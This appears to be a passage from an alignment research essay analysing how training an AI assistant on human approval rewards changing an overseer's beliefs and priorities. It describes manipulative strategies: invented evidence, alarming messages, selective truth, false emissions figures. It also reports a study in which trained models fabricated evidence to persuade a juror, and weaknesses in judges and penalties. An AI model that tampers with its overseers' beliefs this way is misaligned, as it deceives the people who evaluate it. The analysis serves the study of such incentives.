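The same product appears in a standard model of how people train AI systems. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what a system did. An evaluator estimates each option's expected value from what she believes happened, and her chance of preferring one option is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the difference in expected value. The paper keeps her values fixed. If they change with her beliefs, neither factor in the product is fixed, and the coupling between beliefs and values matters.

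If R is the rate at which people approve, the S-shaped curve also makes the effect of a belief depend on the priority, even when the two are added before the curve is applied. Developers who fit a reward to people's comparisons can undo the curve, but the product of probability and value remains.

Some preferences contribute to a rating separately from beliefs. An inspector's liking for short reports probably adds the same amount to her rating whether or not she thinks the bridge is weak. But learning about corrosion is also unlikely to change how long she likes her reports to be. Beliefs are most likely to shape preferences about the same subject, and those are also the preferences that expected utility multiplies by beliefs.

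The best objection is that people often don't multiply. *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual’s style* (Wong, Bongioanni and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the choices of 144 people between options that differed in reward and in the chance of winning it. A mixture of adding and multiplying fitted the choices best, with an average weight of 0.32 on multiplying. That weight was almost zero for 32 participants. *Additively Combining Utilities and Beliefs* cites other experiments in which adding explained the choices of humans and other primates better than multiplying did.

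These findings weaken the case for a pure product, but they come from a rather different task. Wong and colleagues' participants read the size and probability of a reward from the colour and angle of a bar, whereas an overseer judges work whose value to them depends on what they have just learned.

Much of the problem remains even if the inspector's rule is only modestly different from the additive one. Suppose the inspector's chance of signing gives the original matching rule a weight of 0.32 and the additive rule a weight of 0.68. The explanation then scores between about 0.41 and 0.60, so whether it beats the second reviewer still depends on q. Silence scores about 0.59, and explaining beats it only if q is above 0.39.

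## What happens if influence through beliefs is wholly allowed or wholly blocked?

A designer can avoid the unknown coupling by using only one value of the inspector's belief, either the one she holds after the explanation or the one she would have held without it. Every blocked arrow then starts at the action, so experiments determine the score. But if the score uses the new belief throughout, the assistant has a reason to change her priorities, and if it uses the old one, the assistant has no reason to teach her anything.

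### Two scores that experiments can supply

Suppose the designer blocks only A→P. The assistant gets no credit for changing the inspector's priorities directly, through its tone for example. It gets full credit for whatever her new beliefs do, including what they do to her priorities. Call this the open-belief objective. Its score is

E[R(a, B(a), P(ā, B(a)))] = Σ r(a,b,p) · Pr(p | ā,b) · Pr(b | a),

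where the sum runs over all values of b and p, and Pr(b | a) is the share of inspectors who believe b after the explanation. Her belief in silence no longer appears, so the coupling doesn't either.

An experimenter may not need to install beliefs in anyone. If the noise terms are independent, the experimenter can run an ordinary trial and estimate the middle factor from how priorities vary with beliefs in the group that heard no explanation. The group that heard the explanation gives the other two factors. This fails if the explanation produces beliefs that nobody in the first group holds.

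Now suppose the designer blocks A→B as well. Call this the closed-belief objective. Only the last factor changes:

E[R(a, B(ā), P(ā, B(ā)))] = Σ r(a,b,p) · Pr(p | ā,b) · Pr(b | ā).

Her beliefs and priorities stay as they would have been if the assistant had said nothing. The assistant can get credit only through A→R, for instance by sending the form already filled in.

In the example where the inspector has two plans and signs when her belief and priority agree, explaining scores 1 under both objectives for every value of q. The penalty on teaching disappears because her belief always comes with the priority it produces.

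The case of the inspector who has only the closure plan shows how the objectives differ. Believing the bridge is weak and putting safety first each raise her chance of signing by 0.5. Suppose the assistant can also send two less honest messages. One is alarming but contains no facts. It makes every inspector put safety first, but the share who think the bridge is weak stays at 40%, as when the assistant says nothing. The other describes an invented crack and convinces 90% of inspectors that the bridge is weak.

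| Action | Actual feedback | Open-belief | Closed-belief | Held-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Explain honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Alarm without facts | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Invent a crack | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Hand over to the second reviewer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Blocking A→P removes the alarming message's entire advantage over silence, as intended, so the assistant stops lying. But the closed-belief objective also removes the advantage of explaining, so the assistant hands the case over without explaining it.

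How much the closed-belief objective removes depends on what B covers. If B is only what the inspector believes about the bridge, the assistant can still earn credit for a report she finds clear. If B is everything she believes, the objective leaves very little to reward, since people usually approve of work because they have come to believe it is good.

The open-belief objective has a different problem. It leaves the path A→B→P→R open, so the graph admits a control incentive as Everitt and colleagues define it, and in this example the assistant does have one over the inspector's priorities. If her priorities alone were what they would have been had the assistant stayed silent, the score for explaining would fall from 0.7 to 0.55. So half of the assistant's gain from explaining comes from changing her priorities.

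### The three-way conflict

A designer would like an objective that rewards teaching, removes the control incentive over preferences and has a score that experiments determine. If the graph contains A→B, B→P, B→R and P→R, no choice of blocks guarantees all of these. The argument combines the control-incentive criterion with the recanting-witness criterion:

1. To reward teaching, an open path must run from A through B to R.
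2. To remove the control incentive over preferences, no open path may run from A through P to R.
3. The teaching path must therefore avoid P. The only such path is A→B→R, so A→B and B→R are both open.
4. The path A→B→P→R must contain a block. Since A→B is open, the block is on B→P or P→R.
5. B now has an open path from the action, an open path to the feedback and another path to the feedback with a block on it. That makes B a recanting witness, so by the theorem that Avin and colleagues proved, experiments do not determine the score.

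The bridge graph has six arrows and so 64 possible sets of blocks. Ten of these sets satisfy the first two steps, but they give only two different objectives, the held-preference objective and a version of it that also blocks A→R. Farquhar and colleagues therefore couldn't have made their objective identifiable just by cutting different arrows without giving up one of the other aims.

Still, the conflict does not arise for every function. If feedback is additive, as it is for the closure-plan inspector, the held-preference objective meets all three aims.

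Changing the setup to remove an arrow would also help. If the designer asked the inspector only whether the report was accurate, her priorities might not affect her answer, and P→R would disappear. But then the assistant would learn nothing from her about how to trade off safety against traffic, which may be why the designer wanted her feedback.

### Is it wrong to change someone's priorities by informing her?

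The strongest argument for the open-belief objective is that the incentive it leaves in place may be harmless. If asked why she had started to care more about safety, the inspector could point to the corrosion. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention their earlier finding that students' educational preferences can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. A designer who gave a tutor no credit for such changes would be treating the students' mistakes as worth protecting.

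*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) supports part of this defence. It describes persuasion through reason, evidence and sound argument as a process people usually regard as ethically permissible. It also warns that a permissible process can have a harmful outcome, so even the effects of honest teaching would need some attention.

The more serious objection is that lies also work through A→B. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) separates sound, unbiased arguments from lies, pressure and arguments that are technically true but misleading, but a causal graph doesn't. Under the open-belief objective, inventing a crack scores 0.9 and explaining honestly scores 0.7. The lie also scores higher under the held-preference objective, but by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

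Selective truth is harder to deal with than lying. Suppose the assistant describes the corrosion accurately but leaves out a load test that the bridge has just passed. If this account convinces 80% of inspectors, it scores 0.8 and beats the full explanation, even though it contains no false sentences. The assistant could also describe a bridge collapse in another country. The story might be accurate but irrelevant to this bridge, and the assistant would still get credit if it changed the inspector's beliefs about collapses and those beliefs made her more cautious.

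This danger arises when a particular belief raises the overseer's approval. It doesn't arise with the two-plan inspector, since the assistant gains nothing by moving her towards either belief. But it is probably common, because overseers nearly always approve more when they believe the assistant has done its job well.

### Belief tampering

An agent engages in belief tampering when it changes its overseer's beliefs in unintended ways to gain reward. Suppose an AI system is chief executive of a company whose shareholders score its work. At first they want only profit, but if they learned that the company was contributing to global warming, they would accept lower profits in return for lower emissions. A system that scores well on profit alone then has a reason to give them false emissions figures or persuade them that global warming isn't real.

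The shareholders' preferences don't change in this story because the system has used their beliefs to prevent a change that honest information would have produced. A penalty on preference change therefore wouldn't apply. Under the open-belief objective, honest figures could lower the system's score by changing what the shareholders want. The held-preference objective, with silence as the default, removes this way of lowering the score.

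One possible safeguard is to train a new agent after each round of feedback. Once an overseer has read an agent's messages, her later scores are used only to train its successor. The agent has nothing to gain from changing those scores, because it will never receive them. Anthropic has retrained assistants from scratch in this way, though to get better data rather than to prevent tampering.

But the inspector's beliefs change *within* a round. She reads about the invented crack, believes it and signs. The next agent then learns from her high score that inventing cracks works well. This new agent hasn't tampered with anyone yet, but it has learned from the results of earlier tampering. (A frozen model of her preferences would need similar care about the data used to build it.) The safeguard also doesn't suit methods in which a person and an agent must interact during a task.

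A designer could instead let the overseer judge a message's effect before she reads it. A second model would summarise how the message seems intended to change her beliefs, and she could refuse to read it if she disliked the change. This works only if the summary affects her less than the message would. That seems plausible for a long political argument, where she could see from the summary, without reading the argument, that the aim was to make her more extreme. Reading and judging the summaries might roughly double the time people spend on feedback.

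For the bridge, though, the summary would leave out whether the pier is actually cracked, which is the most important fact. "This message is intended to convince you that the pier is cracked" describes an honest warning and a lie equally well. The inspector might learn from it that a message was meant to influence her priorities, but someone would have to look at the pier to find out whether the message was true.

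### Limits on how far a system may change a person

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences, and they try to limit how. In their framework, a system estimates what would be good for a person and chooses the best policy, but only from policies that satisfy "meta-preferences", which are constraints on how the system may change her. Several of these constraints are relevant when influence through beliefs is allowed.

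The "bounded influence" constraint compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with her expected preferences under a baseline policy. The distance between them must stay within one limit at each step, and the total over time must stay within another. This avoids the recanting-witness problem because an experimenter can measure average preferences under each policy in a separate group.

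But averages also don't show how many inspectors changed their priorities. The distance for the honest explanation is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, whether the explanation changed the priorities of 30% of inspectors or 90%. A limit of 0.4 would allow the honest explanation and rule out the invented crack, for which the distance is 0.5. It would also rule out an equally convincing honest warning about a real crack.

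The choice of baseline could help with this. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. If the baseline for the bridge were a competent engineer who explained everything, an honest assistant might produce almost no distance. But the designer would need to know what a competent engineer would say, and that may be the hard part for advanced systems.

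Another constraint, "epistemic integrity", requires that the expected factual error not increase for any belief that influences preferences. If the bridge is sound, the invented crack raises the share of inspectors who are wrong about its soundness from 40% to 90%, so the constraint rules the message out. If the bridge is weak for some other reason, the lie reduces that share from 60% to 10%. The constraint then rules out the lie only if the designer has listed the existence of that particular crack among the relevant beliefs. Kanwal and Tran restrict the constraint to factual errors and advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

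They also propose "reflective endorsement", a test of whether the person, judging by her final preferences, would reject what happened to her. This test is sensible after ordinary learning but much less useful after successful manipulation. Bob, the viewer whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, would presumably like his new videos and so would not reject what happened to him.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits, the baseline and the method of estimating errors for later work. Even if these were settled, the constraints would not remove the control incentive, because the system would still gain by changing preferences up to the limit.

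### What happens when training rewards belief change?

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence about which messages an open path encourages. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they trained small language models to act as prosecutors in simulated trials. They used records of 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey, dating from 1674 to 1913, and kept 100 of them for testing. The prosecutor model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

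A judge model then checked each trial for 42 persuasion strategies. Wei and colleagues class 11 of these as misaligned because they either distort the facts, such as by inventing evidence, or coerce the juror, such as by telling the juror what probability to adopt.

Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who started at a 10% probability of guilt, the 4-billion-parameter model raised that probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average increase was 0.37 before training and 0.86 after. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial grew by more than a quarter. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the models had instructions to be honest about what they presented. In one historical theft case, for example, a trained prosecutor cited invented surveillance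 video from a pub.

The habit carried over when the models had to persuade people to view a house or follow nutrition advice, tasks they weren't trained on. Not all of it was deliberate lying, since models with more persuasion training accepted more invented claims as true when Wei and colleagues asked about them.

Misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the strategies associated with the largest changes in belief, after adjustment for the case, the prompt and the model. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes. So honest persuasion worked in these trials too, but the reward did not favor it over the other strategies.

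The experiment is probably harsher than most human oversight. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it doubted fabricated claims less than it should have, whereas an inspector can visit the bridge to check a claim. A prosecutor also always pushes in one direction, while an assistant does so only when approval favours a particular belief. No human served as a juror, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown.

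Wei and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing the models' misaligned strategies. The table shows the reduction in misaligned strategies per trial. The first three rows show the effect before persuasion training began, and the last two show it after 200 steps of training with a penalty of 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the judge found.

| Safeguard | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
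| Instructions listing allowed and forbidden strategies | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Instructions and clean examples from the model itself | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Instructions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Instructions and penalty | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Instructions and examples alone didn't keep the models from misaligned strategies once training rewarded belief change without a penalty. The models soon went back to those strategies, sometimes after reasoning correctly about which ones were forbidden. Models taught to recognise fabrications became almost perfect at it, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

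Penalties worked better, but they limited how much the rise in the juror's belief improved. With instructions and a penalty, that rise improved by only about 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% with a plainer prompt and no penalty. Most of the reduction was also in coercion. Distortion was harder to remove, which is a problem for the open-belief objective because distortion turns teaching into deception.

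A penalty for lying is effective only if the judge catches lies often enough. Suppose the designer of the bridge assistant deducts 0.3 whenever a judge catches an invented crack. The lie scores 0.9 before the penalty and the honest explanation scores 0.7, so lying still scores higher on average if the judge catches fewer than two-thirds of the lies. Wei and colleagues asked human annotators to check their judge's verdicts on 30 trials, and the annotators agreed with 95% of them. That is encouraging, but the annotators were reviewing verdicts they had already seen, which may have raised the agreement. They could also compare every claim with a complete list of evidence, which few overseers have.

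Even a perfect judge of this kind would miss selective truth-telling. Wei and colleagues' list of *aligned* strategies includes framing, and also presenting information that confirms what someone already believes. The prosecutor's task included choosing which evidence to reveal. A bridge assistant trained with the same penalty could describe the corrosion accurately, never mention the load test, and lose no points.

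## Do beliefs cause preferences, and can the graph be redrawn without that edge?

The three-way conflict arises only if the graph has an arrow from belief to preference. Without B→P, a designer could reward teaching, remove the incentive to steer preferences, and still have a score that experiments can determine. Whether the arrow belongs in the graph depends partly on what P stands for, which the designer has some freedom to choose.

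### Wanting the bridge closed and wanting people safe

The inspector may want the bridge closed only because she thinks it is weak and doesn't want anyone hurt. Her preference for closing it is then *derived*, because it depends on what she thinks closing will lead to. Her preference that people stay safe is *basic* if she holds it for its own sake. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) call preferences over fully described outcomes "fundamental". They explain that, on the standard theory of rational choice, new information can change what an agent prefers to do but never changes her fundamental preferences.

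Suppose again that the inspector values closing the bridge at p, the probability that it is weak, times the weight she gives to a collapse, minus a penalty for the delay. With a weight of 10 and a penalty of 4, closing beats keeping it open by

10p − 4.

At p = 0.2 this is −2, so she wants the bridge open. At p = 0.8 it is +4, so she wants it closed. Her preference between the plans has reversed, but the 4 and the 10 haven't changed. Every change in p changes the derived preference by ten times as much. It would stay the same only if she didn't mind whether an open bridge was weak or sound.

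The earlier examples left this distinction open. An inspector who comes to "put safety first" may be giving safety more weight than she used to, or she may have learned that safety is at stake. In the second case, the arrow from B to P exists only because her opinion of the plan follows from her beliefs and the weights she already had. No designer could remove that arrow while P includes her opinion of the plan.

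### The graph with basic values only

Now let P hold only the weights, which in this example are the 4 and the 10. If those weights don't depend on what she believes, the model becomes

B = f_B(A, ε_B)

P = f_P(A, ε_P)

R = f_R(A, B, P, ε_R).

Her preference between the plans no longer needs a node, because f_R works it out from her beliefs and her weights. The designer blocks A→P and leaves everything else open. The held-preference objective is then

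E[R(a, B(a), P(ā))] = Σ r(a,b,p) · Pr(b | a) · Pr(p | ā),

where p now stands for a set of weights. Her belief in silence has dropped out. B is no longer a recanting witness, because its only route to the feedback is B→R, which is open. The one blocked arrow starts at the action, so by the result that Avin and colleagues proved, experiments determine the score if the noise terms are independent.

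Suppose an inspector who thinks the bridge is weak has p = 0.8 and one who thinks it is sound has p = 0.2. As before, 40% think it is weak if the assistant stays silent and 70% do if it explains. When the assistant stays silent, half the inspectors give a collapse a weight of 10 and the more cautious half give it 25. An inspector signs the closure plan if p times her weight is more than 4. The cautious inspectors always sign, since even 0.2 × 25 is 5. The others sign only if they think the bridge is weak. Explaining therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and silence scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, whatever share of inspectors changed their minds.

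The coupling dropped out because the weights don't depend on belief at all. Additivity can't be the reason, because the feedback isn't additive. Believing the bridge is weak determines whether an ordinary inspector signs, but it has no effect on whether a cautious one does.

If an alarming message with no facts in it raised every inspector's weight to 25, they would all actually sign, but the objective would still score the message at 0.70, the same as silence. The objective therefore meets all three aims.

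If the designer instead holds the *derived* preference fixed at what it would be had the assistant stayed silent, explaining also scores 0.70, because each inspector signs exactly when she wants the bridge closed. The assistant would get no credit for teaching her something that ought to change her mind. This seems a good reason to want basic values in P, even apart from identifiability. A derived preference is partly a conclusion, so a designer who shields it from influence also prevents evidence from changing it.

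Redrawing the graph does not remove the incentive to lie. Inventing a crack still affects R through A→B→R, and the objective still rewards it. The new graph has a narrower benefit, which depends on the assumption that basic values don't respond to belief.

### Hume's view, and why it doesn't settle the matter

The best-known defence of something like that assumption goes back to David Hume. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe the Humean picture as one in which beliefs represent the world, desires motivate action, and the two are very different kinds of attitude. Hume held that a preference can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief. On this view, someone who understands the facts and would still rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch a finger has made no mistake of reasoning.

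In some apparent counterexamples, a person acts on a belief about what is good against everything they want. Lewis (1988), in *Desire as belief*, discussed a voter who would love to have one candidate as a colleague and can't stand the other, but votes for the second because that would be better all things considered. He replied for the Humeans that some desires are warm and others cold. The wish to hire the best candidate is still a desire, even though it comes without enthusiasm.

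*A treatise of humean nature* defends a strong version of the view, in which reasoning can produce a new desire only if one of its premises is already a desire. The bridge calculation fits this thesis because the inspector reasons from "I don't want people hurt" and "the bridge is weak" to "I want it closed."

Hume's thesis doesn't rule out the arrow B→P, because the arrow is a causal claim. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, state the thesis as the denial of any *necessary* connection between beliefs and desires, even in a perfectly rational person. Beliefs might still cause basic desires to change in ways that reason neither requires nor forbids. Suppose the inspector learns that an old friend died when a bridge collapsed, and from then on weighs safety more heavily everywhere. The news doesn't *justify* giving a stranger's life more weight than before, but it caused her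 to do so. A Humean can accept this story, and the graph needs the arrow to represent it.

Economists have sometimes gone further than Hume and assumed that basic tastes don't change at all. Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that tastes are stable and the same from person to person, and tried to explain even addiction and fashion without any change in taste. On their account, a heroin user always wanted euphoria, but after past use needs more heroin to produce it. Someone who throws out last decade's jacket always wanted social distinction, which the jacket no longer provides.

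If nothing could alter anyone's basic preferences, the designer's problem would disappear, but there would also be no need for an objective that stops an assistant from trying to alter them. A designer who uses a path-specific objective already thinks that some messages can change basic preferences. It's possible that a message can do this through its tone but never through what it leads people to believe, but she needs an argument for that.

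### Could a basic desire just be a belief?

The opposite view to Hume's, that wanting something is just believing it to be good, would make the problem worse. Basic values would then already be in B, so there would be no separate set of them to put in P.

Lewis gave this idea a precise form and tried to refute it. His "Desire as Belief" thesis holds that a rational person desires a proposition X exactly as strongly as she believes a second proposition, X° (read "X-halo"), which can be taken to mean that X is good:

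desire for X = Pr(X°).

The simplest refutation comes from *Desire as belief II* (1996). It adds one premise, which later writers call invariance: learning that X is true should not change how much you desire X. If the thesis holds both before and after she learns X, then her desire for X equals Pr(X°) beforehand and Pr(X° | X) afterwards. Invariance makes these equal, so

Pr(X° | X) = Pr(X°).

Whether X is good must be statistically independent of whether X is true. The trouble is that ordinary learning destroys this independence.

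Suppose the inspector starts out giving a probability of 1/2 to each of two statements, "the bridge will close" and "closing it is good", and treats them as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. A reliable colleague tells her only that at least one of the statements is true, which rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. The probability that closing is good is now 2/3, but the probability *given that the bridge will close* is still 1/2. The thesis therefore requires her desire for closure to be 2/3 before she learns that the bridge will close and 1/2 afterwards, while invariance requires the two to be the same.

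Lewis's 1988 proof reached the same conclusion using algebra he later thought needlessly complicated. According to Hájek and Pettit, replacing the exact equality with approximate equality or proportionality doesn't rescue the thesis, because the two sides can differ greatly.

If sound, the refutation would show that a rational person's desires can't simply be copies of a fixed set of beliefs about the good. It would not show that beliefs have no effect on desires, so it wouldn't justify removing the edge from beliefs to preferences. Several philosophers also think the refutation fails.

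Bradley and List point out that the argument depends on three claims together: that desires match beliefs about the good, that learning X never changes the desire for X, and that whether X is true can be correlated with whether it is good. Any two of these are consistent, and they think nobody would plausibly hold all three. Where there is a correlation, they see no reason to insist that learning X leaves the desire for X unchanged. If a bridge's closing is evidence about whether closing it is good, your view of closing it may change when you learn that it is closing.

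Their reply includes a construction that bears directly on B→P. They describe each possible world as a pair, with a non-evaluative part (all the physical facts, say) and an evaluative part (what is good or required). They then suppose that a person's probabilities multiply:

Pr(facts and values) = Pr(facts) × Pr(values).

Bradley and List show that under this condition, learning any purely factual proposition leaves the person's evaluative beliefs unchanged. An inspector who meets the condition could learn every fact about the pier and keep the same opinion of how much safety matters. If B covers only facts and P covers her evaluative beliefs, there is no arrow from B to P, even though her values are beliefs.

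The arrow belongs in the graph if factual news in practice changes how much a person cares about things. The dispute between Humeans and their opponents doesn't settle this, since a Humean may need the arrow to account for the friend who died, and an anti-Humean may do without it.

The multiplying condition is also easy to break. If the inspector thinks experienced engineers are good judges of how cautious to be, then a fact about what they do is evidence about how cautious she should be. Bradley and List don't suggest that facts and values can always be separated.

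Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue against invariance more directly. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a proposition's desirability can be read as how welcome the news that it is true would be. News that the council has funded the repairs is very welcome when the inspector thinks it unlikely. It becomes less welcome as she grows surer of it, and once she is certain, it is no longer news. Desirability in this sense nearly always changes with belief, so the premise Lewis needed is false in the theory he was using.

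Anyone measuring preferences could mistake a change in beliefs for a change in values. The inspector in the example still cares about repairs, and her basic values never changed. But a designer who inferred P from how pleased the inspector was by each piece of news would find a strong arrow from B to P.

Hájek and Pettit describe another way to avoid Lewis's result. They note that Lewis held the meaning of "X is good" fixed while the person's beliefs changed. On some theories of ethics, what counts as good depends partly on the state of mind of the person judging, so the proposition on the right of the equation can change too. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that a version of causal decision theory might also help. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the proof relies on an assumption that is false given Lewis's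 own commitments.

A more modest thesis may survive. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires a thing in proportion to its expected goodness, which allows for many degrees of goodness instead of two. Broome thought Humeans and anti-Humeans could both accept this. The thesis is still contested. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, while Stefánsson and Bradley show that it is consistent with decision theory if the contents of propositions about value aren't fixed.

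Broome's version is probably the most realistic for an overseer who isn't sure what she values. Suppose the inspector thinks the right weight is equally likely to be 10 or 25. She would act as though it were 17.5. If she learned a fact that raised her probability for 25 to 0.8, she would act as though it were 22. Any fact that bears on how much safety matters would then affect her weight through her beliefs, so the graph would again need an arrow from beliefs to preferences.

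### When something other than information changes what people want

Many changes in what people want don't look like learning or like a change in a weight. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2011) describe a businessman who devotes his life to charity after surviving a plane crash, and someone who loses racist preferences after becoming close to a new neighbour. The businessman presumably already knew that charities exist and that people die.

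Their explanation is that people judge options only by the properties that motivate them at the time. In their example, an agent choosing between cakes ranks combinations of properties in a fixed order: sweet and healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither. If only sweetness is on the agent's mind, the agent prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. If health comes to mind as well, the preference reverses, even though the agent may have known all along which cakes were healthy.

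In this model, the ranking of combinations, which Dietrich and List call the weighing relation, stays stable. A designer could use this ranking as P and hope that beliefs don't affect it. But the graph then needs another node, M, for the properties that currently motivate the inspector, with arrows A→M and M→R.

Both allowing and blocking influence through M can cause problems. If the designer allows it, the assistant gets credit for an alarming message that gives the inspector no information and merely keeps collapses on her mind. Dietrich and List mention the political art of getting voters to think about policies along a different dimension, which is often manipulative and needn't involve any false statements. If the designer blocks it, the old problem may return, because learning about corrosion is itself a good way to bring safety to mind. With an arrow B→M and a block on the way from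 M to the feedback, B is a recanting witness again, now because of its effect on M rather than P.

We could also remove M by describing outcomes in more detail. Perhaps the inspector always preferred "closing a bridge when I'm thinking about collapses" to keeping it open, and she only learned from the message which situation she was in. With enough detail, many changes in preference can be redescribed as changes in information, with basic preferences staying fixed.

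Dietrich and List give several reasons why this rewriting doesn't work in general. Bayesian learning can't raise the probability of an outcome that the agent had ruled out or never thought of. Learning also tends to go one way, because information narrows the possibilities, whereas people's preferences switch back and forth. And an agent whose basic preferences never change should be consistent over time, so the rewriting can't describe someone who stays out of a bar because they expect the wine to be too tempting once they're inside. Even where the rewriting works, it gives the agent beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely divided outcomes, which is not very plausible psychologically.

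To compute the new objective, the designer needs Pr(p | ā), the share of inspectors who have each set of basic values. If those values are preferences over outcomes described in such fine detail that no inspector has ever considered them, it isn't clear what the designer would measure to estimate this share, and removing the arrow from the diagram would replace one missing number with another.

Richard Bradley's work suggests a more useful distinction. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares a model in which only new information changes preferences, one that also allows changes in prior beliefs, and one that allows changes in fundamental desires. Only the third allows an arrow from B to basic values. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) makes belief-driven preference change depend on the person's *conditional* preferences staying the same, which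 someone could try to check.

For the inspector, these are her answers to how much better closing would be if the bridge were certainly weak, and if it were certainly sound. With her original weights, closing is better by 6 in the first case and worse by 4 in the second. If the explanation raises p from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves these answers alone, her overall preference for closing should rise from −2 to 4. If she now says that closing a weak bridge is better by 21, her weights have changed too. Asking some inspectors after an explanation and others after silence would show whether their average answers differ, but that comparison alone wouldn't show whether their beliefs or the assistant's tone caused the difference.

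### What happens when people learn the facts

Survey experiments give some idea of how strongly people's beliefs affect their preferences. Researchers usually give a random half of the respondents a fact about a policy, then ask everyone what they want done.

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) ran online survey experiments with about 4,000 Americans, showing a randomly chosen group interactive information about income inequality, taxes and economic growth. The information greatly changed their views about inequality but only slightly moved their preferences about taxes and transfers. The exception was the estate tax, where telling people how few estates pay it more than doubled support for it.

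Support for a tax is a derived preference, and the estate-tax result looks like a clear example. Someone who dislikes taxing ordinary families can oppose the estate tax while believing that those families pay it, then support it after learning that they don't, without any change in values. Answers to whether inequality is "a serious problem" are harder to classify because they depend on both how much inequality a person thinks there is and how much they mind it.

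Other experiments have found even weaker links. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years. Correct figures reduced people's estimates of the size of the immigrant population but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) tested corrections of claims Donald Trump had made in the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their feelings about him barely changed.

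This seems at first to help the designer. If believing the bridge was weak made the two-plan inspector only 10 percentage points more likely to put safety first, the range of possible scores would shrink from 0.6 to 0.06.

But these experiments measured attitudes to policies and politicians, not basic values. A small effect on a derived preference could mean that the fact wasn't very relevant to it, or that people doubted the proposed remedy. Kuziemko and colleagues found signs of such doubt in respondents' low trust in government. The results are also averages across people who briefly saw one or two facts, on subjects where many had already made up their minds. An overseer who reads an assistant's reports every day, on matters she had no opinion about before, could respond quite differently.

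Conversations with AI systems can be much longer and better targeted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments measured how far people agreed with a political statement, which is again mostly a derived preference, and factual claims clearly changed it. But the experiments can't show whether people came away caring about different things or only believing different things, and whether the graph can be redrawn without the edge from beliefs to preferences depends on which it was.

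A better study would measure beliefs, conditional preferences and overall support in the same conversation. The evidence so far indicates that beliefs affect derived preferences, but unevenly. Their effect on basic values is mostly unmeasured, so it would be rash to assume that there is no arrow between them, though the effect may well be weak for a value like not being hurt.

### Feedback mostly shows derived preferences

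Even if basic values don't depend on belief, a designer has to find out what they are, and an approval or a rating doesn't separate them from beliefs. In the bridge calculation, the inspector's feedback depends on p times the weight she gives to a collapse. An inspector with a probability of 0.8 and a weight of 10 would make the same choice and give the same rating as one with a probability of 0.4 and a weight of 20, because both products are 8.

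The designer could ask the overseer about the weight, using the conditional questions above. This seems feasible for a bridge. It is harder for an essay, a business plan or a piece of software, where many outcomes matter and the overseer may never have compared them. The overseer could also state her beliefs with each rating, if the designer trusts her to know them. Otherwise, the designer has to assume what she believed, and a wrong assumption brings back the arrow from beliefs to preferences.

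Suppose every inspector gives a collapse a true weight of 10, and nothing the assistant writes can change that. The designer learns only the product of probability and weight, from the ratings inspectors give when the assistant writes nothing, and assumes that they all put the probability at 0.5. Inspectors who think the bridge is sound put it at 0.2, which gives a product of 2, and those who think it is weak put it at 0.8, which gives a product of 8. The designer therefore records a weight of 4 for the first group and 16 for the second, even though the groups differ only in their beliefs.

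The designer now scores the explanation by combining each inspector's recorded weight with her real belief after hearing it. An inspector counts as signing only if the product is more than 4. One who changes from "sound" to "weak" gets 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the objective counts her as refusing a closure plan that she would sign. Only those who would think the bridge weak in both cases count as signing, and their share is the unknown q, which is at most 0.4. Silence scores 0.4 with either the true or the recorded weights. Explaining would have scored 0.7 with the true weights, but with the recorded ones it scores q, so it can never beat silence.

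## When is "new beliefs with old preferences" not a coherent state of a person?

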